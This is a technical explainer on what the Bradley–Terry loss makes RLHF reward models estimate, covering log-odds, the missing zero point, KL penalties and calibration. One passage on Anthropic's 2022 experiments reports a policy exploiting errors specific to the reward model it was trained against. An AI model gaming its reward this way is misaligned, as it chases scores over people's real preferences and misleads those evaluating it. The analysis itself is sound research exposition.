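# What the Bradley–Terry Loss Makes a Reward Model Estimate

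## The pairwise logistic loss and the log-odds it fits

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that should be higher for responses people like better. Developers use reward models to train language models for qualities such as tact or clarity, which nobody knows how to write as a formula. The most common kind learns from comparisons. A person reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the picked responses tend to score above the rejected ones. The rule for this adjustment comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that is decades older than language models, and it also determines what the score can mean.

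Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask raters, who may be people or other AI models, which response is better, and fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score these with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make high-scoring responses more likely. Raters take part only in the second step, so in the third the reward model scores responses that no rater has seen.

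Each training record contains a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the response the rater rejected, but no numerical score for either response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a rater may be able to choose confidently between two responses without knowing whether one deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code. For reasoning tasks, developers also train reward models on correctness labels. But Lambert writes that most preference tuning still relies on Bradley–Terry models, and in *Lecture 8* of his course he adds that almost everyone reduces whatever the raters supply to pairs of chosen and rejected responses for this loss. Direct preference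 optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but Zhao derives its loss from the same Bradley–Terry formula. All of this comes from textbooks and lectures. The large laboratories publish little about their own training, so it is hard to say precisely how much of it depends on Bradley–Terry reward models today.

### The loss and its minimum

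The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength π and sets the probability that item A beats item B to

P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

In a reward model the items are responses to one prompt, and the score r is the logarithm of the strength. Substituting e^r for π and dividing through by the numerator gives

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 50%, large positive numbers to nearly 100%, and large negative numbers to nearly 0%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the score gap.

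Training minimises the pairwise logistic loss, which for one record is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

or minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made. A gap of 2 in the rater's direction costs 0.13, a gap of zero costs 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13. In practice, as Lambert describes it, developers take a language model, add a small layer that reads off a single number at the end of the response, run both responses through it and subtract. They usually make one pass over the data, because more passes lead to overfitting. Statisticians would recognise the whole exercise as logistic regression on score gaps.

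To see what number this procedure aims at, suppose that raters compare the same two responses, A and B, without end, and that a rater drawn from the pool prefers A with probability p. Call p the preference probability. Let d be A's score minus B's, and let training move it freely. A share p of the labels then costs −log σ(d) each, and the rest cost −log(1 − σ(d)) each, so the average loss is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

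The derivative of the term with p in front is −p(1 − σ(d)), and that of the other term is (1 − p)σ(d). Added together they leave

L′(d) = σ(d) − p.

The loss stops falling where σ(d) = p, which means

d = log(p / (1 − p)).

Because σ(d) − p increases with d, it is zero only at d = ln(p/(1 − p)), where the expected loss is at its minimum. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds that a rater prefers A, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds. With unlimited data, the fitted score gap therefore equals the log-odds of the preference and depends on nothing else about A and B.

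| Preference probability | Odds | Fitted score gap | Average loss at the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.06 |

When raters disagree, even a perfect reward model has a loss above zero. If they split 75 to 25, its average loss is 0.56. The effect of a given change in the score gap also depends on the starting probability. Raising the predicted probability from 50% to 60% takes a 0.41 increase in the gap, while raising it from 90% to 99% takes 2.40.

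The table stops short of 100% because no finite gap fits a unanimous pool. With p = 1 the slope σ(d) − 1 is negative everywhere, so the gap grows for as long as training continues. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives Ford's condition for preventing this: however one divides the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Data for reward models rarely come close to meeting this condition. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that raters typically compare a given response with only one other, once. It contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. More than 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots gave each chatbot over 26,000 contests on average, plenty to estimate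 130 separate scores. A reward model uses one network to compute all its scores from the text, rather than fitting a separate score for each response, so widening the gap for one pair indefinitely would also widen the gaps for similar pairs.

The gradient gives the direction and size of the correction from each label. A label for A over B raises A's score and lowers B's by equal amounts, in proportion to 1 − σ(d), the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. This factor is 0.10 if the model already scores the chosen response 2.20 higher than the other, and 0.90 if it scores it 2.20 lower. Zhao derives the same kind of factor for direct preference optimization. The model fits the data when opposing corrections cancel. If A is preferred 75% of the time, this happens when the model also gives A a probability of 75%, because three labels in four then push the gap up with a weight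 of 0.25 each and one in four pushes it down with a weight of 0.75.

Real data contain many pairs, and the model cannot set all the score gaps independently. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, up to constants that training cannot change, the expected loss is a weighted average over pairs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual preference probabilities and the model's. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and each pair's weight is proportional to how often it appears in the data. So if some set of scores reproduces all the preference probabilities, and the network can represent it, the loss is lowest there. If no set of scores does, the loss is lowest at the closest approximation by this average, which depends on which pairs the developers collected.

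### Three responses and the additivity assumption

With only two responses, the Bradley–Terry model can match any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 with some reward gap. The model restricts the preference probabilities only when there are at least three responses.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10. The gap between A and C is then 2.20, because r_A − r_C = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C), and σ(2.20) is 90%. In terms of odds, 3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1. A model that fits both 75% figures must therefore predict that raters prefer A to C 90% of the time, even though no rater has compared them.

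This additivity of log-odds is the model's substantive assumption, since the logistic curve alone only converts between probabilities and log-odds. Hamilton and colleagues trace the principle to Good, who proposed it in 1955 as "transitivity of odds". They also show the converse, that if odds multiply along every chain of comparisons, then there are strengths for which the Bradley–Terry formula holds, so the assumption and the model are equivalent. The assumption is strong because ten responses have 45 pairwise preference probabilities, and the model has only nine independent score gaps with which to match them.

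The same survey credits Jech (1983) with a defence of it for the case where we want to judge A against C but can only compare each of them with B. If A beats B and B beats C, we count a win for A over C. If both results go the other way, we count a win for C, and otherwise we reserve judgment. In the example, the first outcome has probability 9/16 and the second 1/16, so the ratio is again 9 to 1. Jech claimed that this reasoning gives the "one and only one correct way" to compare teams in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues find that "a little bold", with reason, because the calculation treats the two results as independent, and they may not be when the same raters make both comparisons.

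Suppose three quarters of the raters always rank three responses A, B, C, and the other quarter always rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 75% of the time, because the same quarter of raters dissents on every pair. No set of scores reproduces all three rates, even though every rater is consistent. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the loss is lowest when the model predicts about 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C, and 82% for A over C. These predictions match each response's overall win rate, which is 75% for A, but are wrong for every pair.

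Votes on Chatbot Arena also violate additivity. Reward models, however, are usually trained on only one pair of responses per prompt, so the comparisons never form a cycle and the data cannot contradict the assumption of additivity.

### Whose preference the probability describes

The quantity p describes a particular pool of raters working under particular conditions. According to Zhao, labels reflect ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values, among other things. Lambert describes the instructions as pages of guidance that laboratories usually never release, and he stresses that the interface shapes the preference it records. Some interfaces let raters mark two responses as "about the same", while others, including the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models, require raters to favor one.

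Including a tie button in the rating interface can change the estimated gap. Suppose half of the raters would choose A, a fifth would choose B, and the remaining 30% see no difference. If the interface has a tie button and the developers discard the ties, the preference probability is 71% and the gap is 0.92. If there is no tie button and undecided raters pick at random, the probability is 65% and the gap is 0.62. Each gap is correct for the procedure that produced it, even though the raters and responses are the same.

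The probability also doesn't show where the disagreement comes from. In one pool, every rater might find the choice close and pick A three times out of four. In another, every rater might have a firm preference, with 75% always picking A and 25% always picking B. Both pools produce labels that favour A 75% of the time, and so the same reward gap of 1.10. To tell them apart, developers would need repeated labels from the same person, or chains of comparisons with the raters' identities attached.

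Sun and colleagues formalize this ambiguity, observing that the papers that established RLHF did not say what the randomness in the Bradley–Terry formula represents when the "players" are responses. In what they call the canonical interpretation, a response has a fixed utility, each rater adds a personal bias to it and then chooses deterministically, and the only randomness is in which rater is drawn. If the difference between a rater's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula results. But they add that one can derive the same formula by keeping the scores fixed and placing the randomness in the act of comparison. The formula is therefore the same whether raters disagree with one another or a single rater wavers between the responses.

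### Hidden quality or summary of choices

People have long interpreted the Bradley–Terry score in two ways, and both are still in use. Some treat it as an estimate of a hidden quality that raters perceive with some error, and others treat it as a compact description of how often people choose one option over another.

The hidden-quality reading goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a person comparing two things perceives each one's true strength plus a random error, and picks whichever seems stronger at that moment. Thurstone assumed the errors were normally distributed, which gives a slightly different curve from the logistic one. The logistic formula came from Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players. Hamilton and colleagues date his paper to 1928, while *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) and *A continuous rating method for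 preferential voting* (2008) date it to 1929. Bradley and Terry, after whom the model is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952.

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula without assuming errors of perception. He started from the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. With only two options, this yields the Bradley–Terry model. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* notes that a Thurstone model whose errors follow a double-exponential distribution gives the same probabilities as Luce's. The formula can therefore be derived with or without assuming a noisy inner quantity.

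Hamilton and colleagues report that the logistic and normal curves usually give very similar fits. In the running example, where A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, Thurstone's normal errors predict that A will beat C 91% of the time, and the logistic formula predicts 90%. The predictions differ noticeably only near certainty. If both rates are 95%, the logistic formula predicts that C will beat A about once in 360 comparisons, and the normal one about once in 2,000, a difference that few preference datasets could detect.

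The summary reading also has derivations. Henery in 1986 and Joe in 1988 looked for the maximum-entropy probabilities that reproduce each item's total number of wins, meaning those that are otherwise as uncommitted as possible. Hamilton and colleagues show in a few lines that these probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model. The derivation doesn't assume a hidden quality, though they note that Luce doubted maximum entropy had any place in the study of choice. The result also explains why the fit to the two camps above preserved every response's overall record.

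Pukdee and colleagues consider a dataset built without raters, in which every "chosen" response comes from a strong language model and every "rejected" one comes, independently, from a weak model. They prove that such data always fit the Bradley–Terry model, and that a response's score is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times likelier the strong model is to write it than the weak one. A response that the strong model is three times as likely to write as the weak one scores 1.10 higher than a response that both are equally likely to write. The loss recovers these scores exactly, but because no one judged the responses, the scores measure only which model a response resembles.

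The loss cannot distinguish between the two readings, because it depends only on who won each comparison, and both readings assign those outcomes the same probabilities. A low loss on fresh comparisons shows that the log-odds are about right, but it is not evidence that a hidden quality underlies them. That conclusion needs further assumptions, which there are reasons to doubt. Lambert reviews the conditions under which a person's preferences can have a single utility function, starting from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, and concludes that essentially none of them hold in RLHF: preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the material is complex, and compress many considerations into one number. This argument considerably weakens the hidden-quality reading. It weakens the summary reading less, because that reading requires only that the log-odds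 be nearly additive.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

The comparisons do not fully determine the scores, and exactly how much they leave undetermined matters whenever someone wants to use a score as a quantity.

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the loss. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt and y the response, then c(x) cancels in the gap between any two responses to x, and every predicted probability stays the same. The constant can differ between prompts, so scores of 3.0 and 1.9 for two answers to a medical question are equivalent to 103.0 and 101.9, whether or not the scores for a poetry question also shift. The comparisons therefore set no zero point and give no basis for saying that a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. A trained network still gives each response a definite score, but the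 level of that score comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the way the network generalises, not from the raters' judgments. A score of 1.10 means "preferred 75% of the time" only against a response to the same prompt that scores zero.

If raters compare A with B and C with D for the same prompt, but never compare across the two pairs, the labels leave one constant undetermined for each pair, rather than one for the whole prompt. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts. If developers collected enough of those comparisons to link all the prompts, only a single overall constant would remain, but developers usually compare only responses to the same prompt.

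Multiplying all scores by a positive constant preserves every ranking but changes the loss. If raters prefer one response to another 75% of the time, the fitted gap between their scores is 1.10 and the average loss is 0.56. Doubling the gap raises the predicted probability to 90% and the average loss to 0.65, while halving it lowers the predicted probability to 63% and raises the loss to 0.59. The data therefore fix the scale of the fitted scores. Each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds that a rater from this pool prefers the higher-scored response by e, about 2.72.

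A reward model used to pick the best of several candidates only has to rank them correctly. Sun and colleagues hold that this is all a reward model has to do, and they propose simpler classifiers that do it as well. But the scale of the scores also matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the term that keeps the trained language model close to its starting point. Zhao's formula for the optimal result divides the score by the strength of the penalty, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

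Even if responses have an underlying quality, no number of comparisons can recover its scale. On the hidden-quality reading with logistic noise, the probability that A wins is σ(q/s), where q is the difference in quality and s is the size of the noise, so it depends only on their ratio. Sun and colleagues remark that the noise constant can be absorbed into the utility values. This is convenient for fitting, but it means that a score gap can't be interpreted as a difference in quality alone. A quality difference of 4 that raters perceive with noise of size 4 gives a score gap of 1, and so does a quality difference of 1 that they perceive with noise of size 1. If the developers replace careless raters with careful ones and the noise falls by half, every score gap doubles even though the responses are the same.

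## InstructGPT's reward model and the missing zero point

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the pairwise loss, so developers who want a score of zero to have a particular meaning have to set it themselves. OpenAI did this in two early RLHF projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Each post came with a summary written by the person who posted it. At the end of training, the researchers shifted the reward model's outputs so that these reference summaries had a mean score of zero. The sentence reporting this gives no reason for it.

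OpenAI did much the same for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI added a constant bias to the reward before reinforcement learning, so that answers written by its contractors scored zero on average. This paper does give a reason, which is that the loss "is invariant to shifts in reward". Both papers describe systems that OpenAI has long since replaced, so they document only past practice.

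The shift makes scores only somewhat easier to interpret. Normalisation makes the reference summaries' scores average zero over the whole dataset, but the reference for any one post may still score 2 or −2, so a summary's score is not its log-odds of beating that reference. The overview by Stiennon and colleagues describes the reward model as predicting the log-odds that "this summary is the better one", without mentioning the summary it is compared with. Ouyang and colleagues state more exactly that the difference between two rewards represents the log-odds.

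### One constant per prompt

InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and training used every pair in each ranking. No pair contained responses to different prompts, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt would fit the labels equally well. The training set had 33,000 prompts, so the labels left about 33,000 of these constants undetermined. OpenAI's bias term fixed only the overall level of the rewards.

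Statisticians usually fix a single undetermined constant by requiring all scores to sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does. This is enough only when comparisons link all the items. Otherwise, each group of linked items must be treated separately, as *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes.

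A trained network still scores all prompts on what looks like one scale. Its score can be written as r(x, y) = g(x) + q(x, y), where g depends only on the prompt. The loss uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so g cancels and the labels constrain only q. But the same weights compute both parts for all prompts. If the network learns from the raters' choices to add a point for a correct calculation, it will probably add about a point on many kinds of prompts, and to that extent scores on different prompts are comparable. The shared weights may also make g higher for recipes than for legal questions, and the loss would not correct this.

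*Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selection across prompts, checks for this by measuring the correlation, across prompts, between a generic reply's score and the average score of the real replies. A high correlation would suggest that the prompt determines much of the score, regardless of the answer's content.

### Why the KL penalty makes the constant harmless

In the use for which OpenAI built these models, the constants do no harm. For one prompt x, let π_ref be the starting language model and π the model in training, usually called the policy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β maximises

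J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where the sums run over all possible responses y. The first sum is the average score and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Now define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

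r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

and putting this into J leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for prompt x multiplies each exponential and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β). This factor cancels, so π\* stays the same.

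Suppose the starting model writes response A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, A scores 1.10 higher, and β is 1. The weight on A triples relative to B, from 0.2 against 0.8 to 0.6 against 0.8, so the best policy writes A 43% of the time. The result is the same whether the scores are 1.10 and 0 or 101.10 and 100. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to bound how far the policy can move. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make any given response at most e^(1/β) times more or less likely than it was under the starting model. Scores between 100 and 101 would give the same bound.

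Direct preference optimization relies on this cancellation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the expression for r above. Its β log Z(x) term is hard to compute because it requires summing over every possible response. But the term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the score gap, leaving a Bradley–Terry loss written entirely in the probabilities of the two language models. The paper also proves that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

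DPO's implicit score for a response is β log(π/π_ref), which is zero when training has not changed the response's probability. This zero point comes from choosing each prompt's constant so that Z(x) = 1, and it sets no standard of quality. If the starting model's responses to a prompt are all equally good, they all score zero, whether their quality is high or low.

OpenAI's bias does not change the best policy, so its most likely benefit is steadier training. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each sampled response changes the policy in proportion to its score times the gradient of its log-probability. Averaged over all possible responses, a constant c(x) in the score contributes c(x) Σ π ∇log π = c(x) ∇Σ π, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. With only a handful of samples, however, the contributions do not cancel exactly, and a large constant adds noise. Rafailov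 and colleagues similarly note that the term β log Z(x) does not affect the optimum, but that without it the gradient can have high variance and learning can become unstable. They describe earlier work as normalising rewards to a mean of zero for every prompt. The two OpenAI papers report only a mean of zero over the dataset, which removes just the part of the constant that all prompts share.

### Thresholds, filters and averages

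Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt is also safe, because the constant shifts all their scores equally. But the constant can affect the result when a rule compares scores from different prompts or compares a score with a fixed number.

Suppose a medical question and a request for a poem each have an acceptable answer written by a human and an unacceptable one written by a language model. Raters prefer the human's answer 90% of the time for both prompts, so the gap between the two answers' scores is 2.20 in each case. Suppose also that the network happens to score every answer to the poem prompt 3 points higher.

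| Response | Raw score | Human answers average zero | Each human answer at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question, acceptable | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Medical question, unacceptable | −1.7 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| Poem, acceptable | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Poem, unacceptable | 1.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 |

A developer who keeps every response with a raw score above 1 keeps the bad poem and throws out the good medical answer. No threshold would sort the four responses correctly, because the bad poem outscores the good medical answer. Yet the reward model has fitted the labels perfectly. OpenAI's kind of normalisation, in the third column, subtracts 2 from every score, which doesn't change their order. Filtering a training set by keeping, say, the top tenth of responses across all prompts has the same problem, because the filter may select responses mostly for their prompts rather than for their quality.

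Subtracting the score of each prompt's own human answer, as in the last column, separates good answers from bad ones here. Each score then means the log-odds of beating that human answer. But developers need a reference answer for every prompt, and if the reference is poor, a bad answer can still score above zero. Subtracting the same amount from every score for a prompt doesn't change how its answers rank, as *Poolwise* confirms for several reward models on 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset.

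*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single reward score "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning", and recommends adding a calibration layer, which converts scores into probabilities, for uses such as safety gating. This is sound advice, but the layer would need the prompt as well as the score. If it used only the score, and the probability rose with the score, it would give the bad poem at least as high a probability as the good medical answer. Someone would also have to label individual answers as acceptable or unacceptable.

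The missing zero point is less of a problem for averages over a test set. When two language models answer the same prompts, each prompt's constant enters both averages and cancels in the difference, so the comparison is unaffected. Ouyang and colleagues made such comparisons when they used their reward model's scores on validation prompts to choose among versions of their supervised model. They also used the scores to choose the best instructions to put in front of GPT-3's prompts, after two of them had spent an hour each looking for candidates. The missing zero does affect an average quoted on its own, or a claim that a model is better at poems than at medical questions because its average score on poems is higher.

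Adding the scores of two reward models is also harmless if the sum goes straight into reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the two constants for a prompt add up to another constant. The constants matter again if the sum is compared with a threshold, or if the scores are combined by a nonlinear rule such as taking the lower of the two. Suppose the first model gives A and B scores of 2 and 0, and the second gives them 1 and 2. The lower scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. Subtracting 3 from both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lower scores become −2 for A and −1 for B, so B wins. A has the higher average score in both cases.

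### Penalties that centre the scores

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met this problem when they combined five reward models into an ensemble, hoping that the models would not all make the same mistakes. They wanted to try the median and the minimum of the five scores, and saw that these are meaningless if each model has its own constant for each prompt. They therefore added a term to the training objective,

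η (r_chosen + r_rejected)²,

with a small positive η, to pull the sum of the two scores towards zero. (Their formula adds this term to a quantity that training maximises, which would push the sum away from zero. The sign is presumably a slip.) In the results, the plain mean usually came at or near the top among the ways of combining scores, and the mean needs no common zero to rank responses to one prompt. So the benefits they report for ensembles do not depend on the penalty.

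When a prompt has a single pair of responses, the loss depends on the difference between the two scores and the penalty on their sum, so a sufficiently flexible network can minimize both. If raters prefer one response 75% of the time, the scores settle at 0.55 and −0.55, with zero as their midpoint.

With several responses per prompt, as in InstructGPT's rankings, the two terms conflict. Summed over all pairs of n responses, the penalty equals η times

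(n − 2) Σ r_i² + (Σ r_i)².

The second part centres the scores, but for three or more responses the first part shrinks them all towards zero, so the gaps between them are smaller than the log-odds. A small η limits this distortion.

Later papers differ on whether to use the penalty. *BaseReward* (2025), a recipe for multimodal reward models, tries weights from 0 to 0.1 and leaves the penalty out of its default training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses it, under the name "Center-Regularized Bradley-Terry", in a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning, and claims that it separates good solutions from bad ones more clearly. Its evidence is a plot of well-separated score distributions, which supports the claim only if the same model, trained without the penalty, separates them less well. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because if each pair contains a correct solution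 and a flawed one, the midpoint of their scores falls between correct and flawed on every prompt, and zero becomes a sensible boundary.

In general, the penalty cannot establish that a response scoring above zero is good. Suppose the two responses to one prompt are both excellent, the two responses to another are both poor, and raters split 75 to 25 on each pair. With the penalty, the scores in each pair are 0.55 and −0.55, so a threshold at zero discards an excellent response and keeps a poor one. The zero point depends on which responses the developers sampled. If a stronger language model supplied the responses for some prompts, a response to those prompts would have to be better to score above zero, even though no rater had asked for a higher standard.

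*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does not set a common zero. It trains software-engineering agents partly on Bradley–Terry scores fitted to comparisons between attempts at the same task with the same outcome. Because these scores do not form a "shared quality scale across tasks", the method standardises them within each group before using them as rewards. An attempt alone in its group gets no Bradley–Terry reward.

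A reward model needs labels other than pairwise comparisons for its zero to mean the same thing on every prompt. For a third task, writing summaries that are faithful to their source, Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on judgments of individual examples instead of pairs. They note that reward models trained this way can be combined without adjustment. If such a model uses a logistic loss on yes-or-no labels, a score of zero means a predicted 50% chance of "yes" on every prompt.

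## Anthropic's 2022 preference models and the size of one unit of score

Comparisons fix the size of a unit of a reward model's score, but not where zero lies. A score gap of 1 means odds of 2.72 to 1 that a rater prefers the higher-scored response. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked this against people's choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper on early assistants built by the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and saw two replies at every turn. In one task they picked the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers trained reward models, which they call preference models, on the helpfulness choices alone or on a mixture of both kinds.

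They also had crowdworkers chat with two assistants at once, and reported the results in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a lead of E points gives a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−E/400)). Setting this equal to σ(d), where d is the score gap, gives

10^(E/400) = e^d, and so E = 400 d / ln 10 ≈ 174 d.

| Score gap | Odds | Preference probability | Elo points |
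|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 3 to 2 | 60% | 70 |
| 1.00 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 191 |
| 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 382 |
| 4.60 | 99 to 1 | 99% | 798 |

Bai and colleagues treat win rates, Elo points and scores as conceptually interchangeable, but they report crowdworkers' preferences in Elo points and reward models' preferences in scores. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, which is equivalent to 49 Elo points or a score gap of 0.28.

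### Predicted and observed choices

The conversion is only useful if the gaps predict what people choose. To test this, Bai and colleagues held back 35% of their comparisons from training. They grouped these pairs by score gap and plotted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scored reply, alongside the curve σ(gap). A reward model is calibrated if its results lie on this curve. For example, when it predicts a 75% chance that crowdworkers will choose the higher-scored reply, they do so 75% of the time.

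The models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the higher-scored reply somewhat more often than the gap in scores implied. The researchers concluded that the scores reliably encoded preference probabilities, at least for replies like those in the training data. If reinforcement learning raised the reward by a given amount, people should prefer the new assistant to the old one at a predictable rate.

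This is good evidence about the crowdworkers' clearer preferences. The crowdworkers recorded how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference, so the check does not cover the closest choices. It also does not cover other people's preferences, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Although the models were calibrated on typical pairs, they still made confident mistakes on unusual ones. In a test that Anthropic's staff wrote by hand, the models scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance.

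Bai and colleagues also write that their models become less calibrated at higher scores. Their direct evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because the calibration plot sorts pairs by the gap between the two replies' scores, not by how high both replies score. In a separate analysis, they kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised it. But two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores, as they note, and even a perfectly calibrated model is right less often when the gap is small.

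In their reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. At first both models gave the policy similar scores. Later the model not used in training scored it lower, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the model it was trained against. The researchers also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training. The policy improved, but its Elo ratings did not match those predicted from the reward model's scores. A one-point gain in reward late in training probably corresponded to odds of less than 2.72 to 1 that people would prefer the higher-scoring snapshot.

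Part of such a mismatch can come from averaging, even if every score gap is right. Suppose a new assistant gains 2.20 points on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest. Its average gain is 1.10, which converts to a 75% win rate, or 191 Elo points. But raters prefer it 90% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second, so its actual win rate is 70%, or 147 Elo points. The conversion between scores and Elo is therefore only approximate for two assistants, although it is exact for one pair of responses.

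### What the unit measures

A calibrated gap gives the probability of a choice, which depends on the raters as well as the responses. On the hidden-quality reading, the gap is the difference in quality divided by the size of the noise in the raters' judgments. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives this form from a more general model of uncertain quality. If we define the raters' sensitivity, meaning how reliably they notice differences in quality, as the inverse of the noise's size, the gap is sensitivity times the difference in quality.

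If every rater becomes half as sensitive to quality, perhaps because they are tired or have less time, every score gap halves. Halving the log-odds means taking the square root of the odds, so 90% agreement (9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). A 99% preference falls to 91%, a 75% preference to 63%, and a 60% preference to 55%. The quality of the responses and their ranking don't change. A reward model fitted to the attentive raters and one fitted to the tired raters could both pass the calibration test, each with its own pool, while the first gives the 90% pair a gap of 2.20 and the second gives it 1.10.

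The unit therefore measures how consistently people choose, and comparisons can recover only the product of sensitivity and quality difference. This makes it risky to compare score gaps from different reward models. If one laboratory reports that its new assistant gained 2 points and another reports a gain of 1, the second may have made the greater improvement but had less consistent raters. Within a single reward model, gaps are proportional to differences in quality only if sensitivity is the same for all pairs.

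### Gaps that need rescaling

Recent work usually rescales a reward model's score gaps before converting them to probabilities, although in theory a model trained with the pairwise logistic loss needs no such adjustment. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which replaces σ(d) with σ(d/T), where d is the score gap and T is the temperature that best predicts a separate set of labels. A temperature above 1 shrinks all gaps and one below 1 widens them, but neither changes which response scores higher.

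Temperature scaling exactly corrects a uniform change in sensitivity. If developers train on comparisons from one pool of raters and want predictions for another pool that is half as sensitive, T = 2 restores calibration. Temperature scaling can also correct an overfitted network whose score gaps are too wide throughout, but not one whose gaps are too wide on some topics and too narrow on others.

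*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), a study of training objectives for reward models, uses 11,026 pairs to fit a separate temperature for each scorer and tests the predictions on 11,535 others. Without this step, a scorer could look worse merely because its scores were in a different unit. After rescaling, the differences in predictive loss between the study's two main training configurations were too small to distinguish from zero.

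In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used Platt scaling, which computes confidence as σ(a × gap + b). Their reward model was trained on users' reactions in real conversations through ordinal regression (a method for ordered categories), not on pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss. They fitted a and b on half of a benchmark, RM-Bench, and used the other half to measure the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, another reward model.

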